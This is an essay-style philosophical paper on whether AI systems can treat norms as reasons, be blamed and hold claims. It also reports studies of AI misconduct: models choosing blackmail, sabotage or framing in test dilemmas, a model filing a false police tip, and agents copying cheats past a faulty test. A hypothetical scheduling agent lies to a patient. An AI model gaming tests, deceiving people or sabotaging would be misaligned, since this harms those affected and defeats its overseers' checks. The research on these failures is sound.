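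A model that suspects it is always being watched is like a shopkeeper who believes that God is watching. This makes conduct when unobserved the hardest of the four tests to run. Researchers can hide a camera from a person fairly easily, but to hide a test from a capable model they must build a whole simulated environment, including websites, colleagues and error messages, with no giveaway.

### Learning the reasons

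Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, had a perfect score on a test for blackmail and similar misconduct. The score is less impressive because, as *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports, Haiku 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling those in the test. It may have learned how to behave in such dilemmas without learning much that would help it when faced with a police form.

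The researchers, who work at Anthropic, compared different ways of teaching an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. At first it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime in 22% of test runs. They trained copies of it on different material:

| Training material | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
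| Nearly three times as much of the material with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test, and it led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. In the advice, the dilemma belonged to the person asking, so the AI had no temptation to resist. Whatever the model learned from helping someone else decide therefore carried over to its own decisions.

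This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn a norm as more than a list of forbidden acts. It fits Fleig-Goldstein's idea that a commitment should persist when circumstances change. It also suggests that proleptic blame may be unnecessary for a model, since this one improved by studying good explanations, without anyone blaming it.

A sceptic can reply that the model learned to play a more scrupulous character and may not hold that character's principles itself. Kutasov and colleagues provide some support for this. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. After a related kind of training, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed.

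Reasons weren't the only thing that helped. Misconduct fell faster during another kind of training when the researchers varied the instructions and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Those descriptions gave the model no moral reasons, so some of the benefit of the richer material may also have come from its variety or quality rather than from the reasons in it.

### Copying a rejected cheat

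Real experiments have tested a case close to that of the operator who forbids an AI agent to delete failing tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited any trick to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. The study included 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents.

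Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Once that record contained a cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw the cheat also cheated.

Vaid then varied what the record showed about the same cheat. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when an added line showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats went on to cheat.

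By Leibo and colleagues' definition, these agents are sensitive to sanctions, because disapproval made the act less likely. The experiments also fit their claim that approval spreads behaviour through a group. When Vaid merely told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such message.

But it would be odd to conclude that the rule stopped binding once a faulty check let a cheat through. Every agent still had the rule in its instructions, and the check had approved the cheat by mistake. Leibo and colleagues could answer that norms depend on the approval of society at large, not of one team and its software. That seems right, but it means the agents were responding to a kind of approval that doesn't create norms.

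The main rival explanation is that agents learned *how* to cheat from the record. Each had a problem that it couldn't solve honestly, and the record contained code that worked. This would explain why so many copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. It might also explain why the toner experiment had a different result. There, news that a regulator had fined another company raised the compliance of the model Grok 4.1 Fast from 8% to 92%. That news contained a warning but no new method of cheating. The two experiments used different models, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

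In all 84 cases where a teammate's cheat had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test, as the instructions asked, instead of copying the cheat. It gave up a passing score to follow a rule its teammate had benefited from breaking, so on this task, at least, it behaved as a norm-follower would.

### After a criticism

An agent that treats a norm as a reason should accept fair criticism and resist unfair criticism. Okamoto and colleagues tested something close to this by neutrally asking models to double-check their choice of toner supplier. Models that had chosen a certified supplier, as the rule required, kept their choice 80% to 100% of the time. Those that had broken the rule often corrected themselves. One model, GLM 4.7 Flash, instead tended to abandon its compliant answers.

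The usual pattern suggests that the rule had some influence on these models even when they broke it, because a merely sycophantic model would have backed down in both cases. A rule has a similar influence on a person who breaks it but admits the fault as soon as someone questions them. But the question gave the model no argument to consider. The model may just have guessed that it had made a mistake, then searched its instructions and found the most obvious one.

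Reminders of a rule also have limits. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate's message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. But once the check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same kind of warning. The warning was still correct, so if the agents had been responding mainly to its content, the check's mistaken approval should not have undone so much of its effect.

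A harder test would mix justified complaints with unjustified ones. A user might confidently tell an agent that it had broken the law by choosing a certified supplier. An agent with second-personal competence should be able to deny this and explain why.

### Noticing what matters and making demands

Most research on the moral abilities of language models tests something easier than whether they treat norms as reasons. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked models for verdicts on cases, and 52 compared those verdicts with a supposedly correct answer. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Almost all the papers used case descriptions that already picked out the morally relevant facts, and only one made the model find them in a raw stream of information.

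Noticing the morally relevant facts may be harder for models than judging them. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research summary, Kilov and colleagues found in 2025 that models generally outperformed non-expert humans on standard written cases. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than the humans. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the Philadelphia tip posed the same difficulty. Claude would surely have said, if asked, that it is wrong to invent a witness to a murder, but nothing in the task pointed out that a real detective might read the form.

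Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and think models are far better at understanding them. They set aside whether a model can be at fault. When they write that a model ought to do something, they mean that its failure to do it could justify blaming its user or developer. High scores on these tests therefore support the claim that models have moral concepts, which Semler requires of any moral agent, but they don't show whether a model can hold itself to a demand.

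Darwall's account also suggests looking at whether models make demands of others, and experiments on fairness offer some evidence. In a standard design, one player divides money unfairly, and an observer can pay to punish that player but gains nothing by doing so. A comparison of 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults found that the models punished unfairness. They reported stronger negative emotion when a division was less fair, and asking them to report their emotions made them punish more. The cost of punishing influenced them less than it influenced people, and they tended to punish either almost always or almost never.

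When the models paid to uphold fairness between strangers, they acted like members of a moral community. But they were trained on a great deal of human writing about outrage and revenge, and may have been continuing a familiar story. Their indifference to cost is also less admirable than it seems if the money had no value to them. Their reports of emotion are evidence about what they write, not about whether they feel anything.

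People normally expect anyone who demands fairness of others to accept the same demand. Researchers could test whether a model does so by having it divide the money in one round and judge someone else's division in another. A model that punished others for a split it had chosen itself would resemble the psychopath who protests that his business partner had no right to cheat him.

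## Whether those who hold AI to account must owe it something

If an AI system had second-personal competence, it could make demands of people as well as answer theirs. Some philosophers think that people cannot hold such a system to obligations while denying it any claims of its own.

Suppose Elena manages a clinic where an AI agent schedules appointments. The agent falsely tells a patient that his doctor is ill so that it can give his slot to someone else. Elena is furious and tells the agent that it owed the patient the truth. It replies that she had told it to say whatever kept the doctors busy. She can ignore the reply, but it is less clear that she can still blame the agent if she does.

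### The reciprocity argument

On Darwall's account, when Elena blames the agent, she assumes that she has the authority to make demands of it. In *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, an interview with Dall'Agnol (2006), Darwall argues that people have this authority simply because they can hold one another accountable.

If that is right, Elena has no qualification that the agent lacks. By blaming the agent, she treats it as having the same ability that entitles her to make demands, so she can't consistently deny that this ability entitles the agent to make them too.

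The argument is weakest where it moves from being able to accept demands to having the authority to make them. Stern's platoon accepts the sergeant's authority without gaining any over her. Likewise, when a mother tells her twelve-year-old son to be home by nine, he gains no power to set a curfew for her. Darwall himself ties only moral obligations to the equal authority of everyone in the moral community. Military obligations rest on the authority to issue orders, and legal ones on legal authority, so he need not object if a legislature gives AI agents duties without personhood.

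But the boy in this example does have claims. If he was late because his mother forgot to collect him, he may say so, and she ought to listen. She wanted him to obey because the rule was fair, so she can't dismiss in advance his complaint that she is applying it unfairly. Similarly, if Elena is holding the agent responsible, and not just adjusting it, she has to consider its excuse.

If she is blaming the agent, she owes it a hearing, because its answer is a reply to her accusation and refusing to hear it would be unfair to the agent. One might object that she should listen only to avoid a mistake, as she would read an error log, but that describes someone who is looking for a fault to repair.

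This conclusion is much weaker than Darwall's. It gives the agent a claim to a hearing, but not to wages, a vote or protection from being switched off. Kind treatment alone would not satisfy that claim. For Darwall, a man who never steps on anyone's foot but answers to nobody still doesn't respect other people as persons. A company could similarly protect its models from abuse as a precaution while denying that a model could ever be entitled to object. Darwall's *Value of Autonomy* draws on Joel Feinberg's view that rights have special moral significance because people can claim them, which allows people to "look others in the eye".

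### Toddlers, dogs and companies

Being a normative subject is different from being a moral patient, something whose interests matter for its own sake. Small children and dogs are clearly moral patients, though they have few obligations or none. Darwall thinks beings who can't make claims for themselves may still have rights, which trustees can claim for them.

Behdadi (2024) goes further in *Blame as participant anger*, arguing that toddlers and dogs can make moral claims themselves. In one example, a father promises his three-year-old daughter Nour that she can lick the frosting off the beaters, then rinses them out of habit, and she cries angrily at him. In another, a visitor keeps reaching for the head of a dog called Molly. Molly ducks, pushes his hand aside and growls, and only then snaps at the air.

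Behdadi's reply to a sceptic who says Nour and Molly are merely frustrated is that frustration ends when the obstacle goes away, whereas blame seeks a response from the person who caused the offence. Nour doesn't expect an apology from a stone that hurts her toe, but she does want her father to show that he understands what he did. If he laughs at her, her anger won't fully subside. Molly warned the visitor, but she tries to avoid or kill mosquitoes without warning them first.

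The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks that holding others responsible and being responsible depend on each other, much as speaking a language and understanding it do. If so, anyone too immature to be blamed is also too immature to blame others. Behdadi accepts that both rely on the same basic abilities, but argues that blame must also be fair. Leaving a pan of fresh cookies alone for half an hour is far harder for a toddler than for an adult, so it would be unfair to hold the toddler to the adult's standard, even though she can object when somebody mistreats her.

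Behdadi's cases show that something can have claims without being answerable for much, but Elena would need the reverse, and they don't show that something could be fully answerable and have no claims. If answering for one's conduct and making demands depend on the same abilities, an AI system that could do the first should usually be able to do the second.

Behdadi, however, understands blame as a kind of anger. An AI system might be Molly's opposite, able to explain and follow a rule about greeting dogs without feeling anything when somebody breaks it, so it couldn't blame anyone in Behdadi's sense. It could still point out that Elena was accusing it of something she had asked for, and her accusation would be just as unfair even if the system felt no anger.

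Companies are another mixed case. They have legal duties, and legal rights to own property and to sue, but philosophers dispute whether they matter morally for their own sake. If a court closed down a company and fully compensated its owners, staff and customers, it would be hard to say who had lost out. The company's legal rights may exist only to protect those people. So a company's duty to pay taxes doesn't show that anyone could wrong the company itself, and legal duties for an AI agent wouldn't show that it has moral status either.

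Interests and second-personal competence also support different claims. A dog has a claim not to be beaten, because beating hurts it, but its owner doesn't owe it a hearing before putting it on a lead. An AI system with second-personal competence and no interests would be owed a hearing before anyone blamed it, but might have no complaint about being switched off.

### Who may blame the system

Not everyone is entitled to blame a person who has done wrong. Standing to blame is the right or authority to hold a particular agent to account. A man who lies constantly, or who talked his colleague into lying, has little standing to blame the colleague for the lie. The colleague can answer "who are you to complain?" without denying that the lie was wrong.

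Elena is like the man who talked his colleague into lying, since she told the agent to say whatever kept the doctors busy. Her instruction does not weaken the patient's complaint, because he had no part in it.

In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) explains why the two differ. Only the person who is owed something can release another from it, just as only the victim of a wrong can forgive it. Elena could release the agent from something it owed her, such as a daily report, but not from telling the patient the truth, because it didn't owe her that.

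A developer's standing to criticise a model for a breach depends on how the developer contributed to it. Having shaped an agent's character doesn't by itself remove the right to criticise it, or parents could never blame their children. But a company that rewarded a model for finishing tasks by any means would be poorly placed to resent it for breaking a promise in order to finish one, much like a father who teaches his son to cheat at cards and is outraged when the boy cheats him. A company that had tried hard to train the model to keep promises would be in a better position.

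Anthropic would have had rather weak standing to resent Claude for the Philadelphia tip, since its own test had led to the tip and its instructions hadn't clearly ruled it out. The detectives had set no such test, so they could resent Claude even if Anthropic couldn't, provided Claude was a fitting target of resentment at all. Anthropic didn't need any standing to retrain its models, however, because correcting a fault isn't the same as blaming someone for it, and having helped cause a fault is all the more reason to correct it.

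The reciprocity argument is most convincing as a claim about standing. If Elena refuses to let the agent answer her, she may lose the right to blame it, but that wouldn't free the agent to lie to patients. Otherwise, a system's duties to everyone else would depend on how fairly its operator treated it. Similarly, a slave owner has no standing to demand loyalty from the people he enslaves, but they still ought not to hurt a passing child. An AI system could therefore have obligations that the people in charge of it have no right to enforce through blame.

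### Closing the tab

One can also use reciprocity to argue in the other direction, that because people owe AI systems nothing, these systems lack something that conversation requires. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues this way about discursive respect, his term for a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. You fail to show it if you ask a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help, then say you were only curious and walk off.

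The argument runs as follows:

1. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives this respect ought to return it, since otherwise they are taking a free ride on the other's efforts.
2. If language models had this respect for us, we would therefore owe it to them.
3. We don't owe it to them. Someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering needn't apologise.
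4. So language models don't have this respect for us.

Almotahari concludes that current models can't be cooperative speakers and therefore can't make assertions in the sense of giving their word. If that is right, the chatbot didn't give Mina its word when it told her she had ninety days to return her boots.

Another possible explanation for why closing the tab seems harmless is that the AI system is now often the abler party. Almotahari allows that we can respect small children and pets in conversation without their owing us the same, because the abler party can fairly do more of the work. An AI system might give full weight to what a user wants without the user owing it anything in return, just as a toddler owes her father no such consideration.

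Almotahari also suggests that models aren't owed this respect because nobody can hurt them by making them "feel small". But being vulnerable in this way means having interests that others can damage. Elena's agent might take careful account of what patients want to know and still lose nothing when they hang up. To rule this out, Almotahari would have to show that only something that can be hurt could give another's aims their proper weight. Unless that is shown, our freedom to close the tab is better evidence that models lack interests than that they lack obligations.

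van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, worry about what happens to people who treat chatbots as partners. Following Darwall, they hold that addressing someone presupposes authority on both sides. Current chatbots imitate the way people talk but lack the moral and rational abilities needed to respect anyone, so they can't recognise a user's authority or be accountable to her. A user who recognises the chatbot's authority anyway gets nothing back, and in the authors' view she debases herself.

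This would make Elena's anger, like her politeness, a mistake, since both treat the agent as somebody. But the argument depends on what chatbots currently cannot do. If a system became able to recognise a legitimate demand, the same premise about mutual authority would count in favour of recognising its demands.

Mosti, in *‘From Now On, I Choose How to Act’*, replies that a person's relationship with a chatbot can matter to how that person ought to act, even if the chatbot can't reciprocate. Mosti bases this relationship on the user's reflection about what to do, following interpretations of Kant such as Korsgaard's. This could explain why Elena should care about how she speaks to the agent, but not why the agent should tell patients the truth, because everything that makes the relationship matter comes from Elena.

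### The Pope's warning

Pope Leo XIV (2026) raised a different objection in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican on 30 October. He said that machines are tools and not persons, since they don't feel joy or pain or know from within what responsibility means, and warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes his concern that victims would be left "to confront a faceless entity".

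The Pope's warning doesn't depend on his view of what machines are. Even if an AI system could understand responsibility, its developer might still use it to avoid blame. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) identifies a similar risk that could arise without any change in the law. When a chatbot takes on a human role, such as a therapist's, people may find it harder to tell who is responsible for bad advice. Company law also gives the Pope's worry some support. Under limited liability, a company's creditors usually can't pursue its shareholders for its debts, and AI developers would have good reason to want the same protection.

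The best reply is that recognising one responsible party needn't excuse another, just as a shop's responsibility doesn't excuse the shop assistant. Legislators chose to protect shareholders from liability, but they don't have to do the same for AI developers. They could hold Elena's clinic liable for everything its agent tells patients, whatever status they gave the agent.

Rights also seem less likely than duties to obscure who is responsible. Laws against cruelty protect dogs, but an owner can't escape liability for a bite by citing them. An owner would have a better excuse if the dog could be said to have breached its own duty. The Pope's warning therefore applies more strongly to those who want to blame AI systems than to those who want to protect them.

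If an AI system could suffer, or could understand an accusation and answer it truthfully, people would wrong it by denying its claims just because companies might abuse that recognition to escape responsibility. The system would then bear the consequences of the companies' misconduct. It is uncertain whether any existing system has such claims. But the risk that its makers will escape responsibility is a reason to write strict liability laws for them, and has no bearing on whether the system can suffer or answer for itself.
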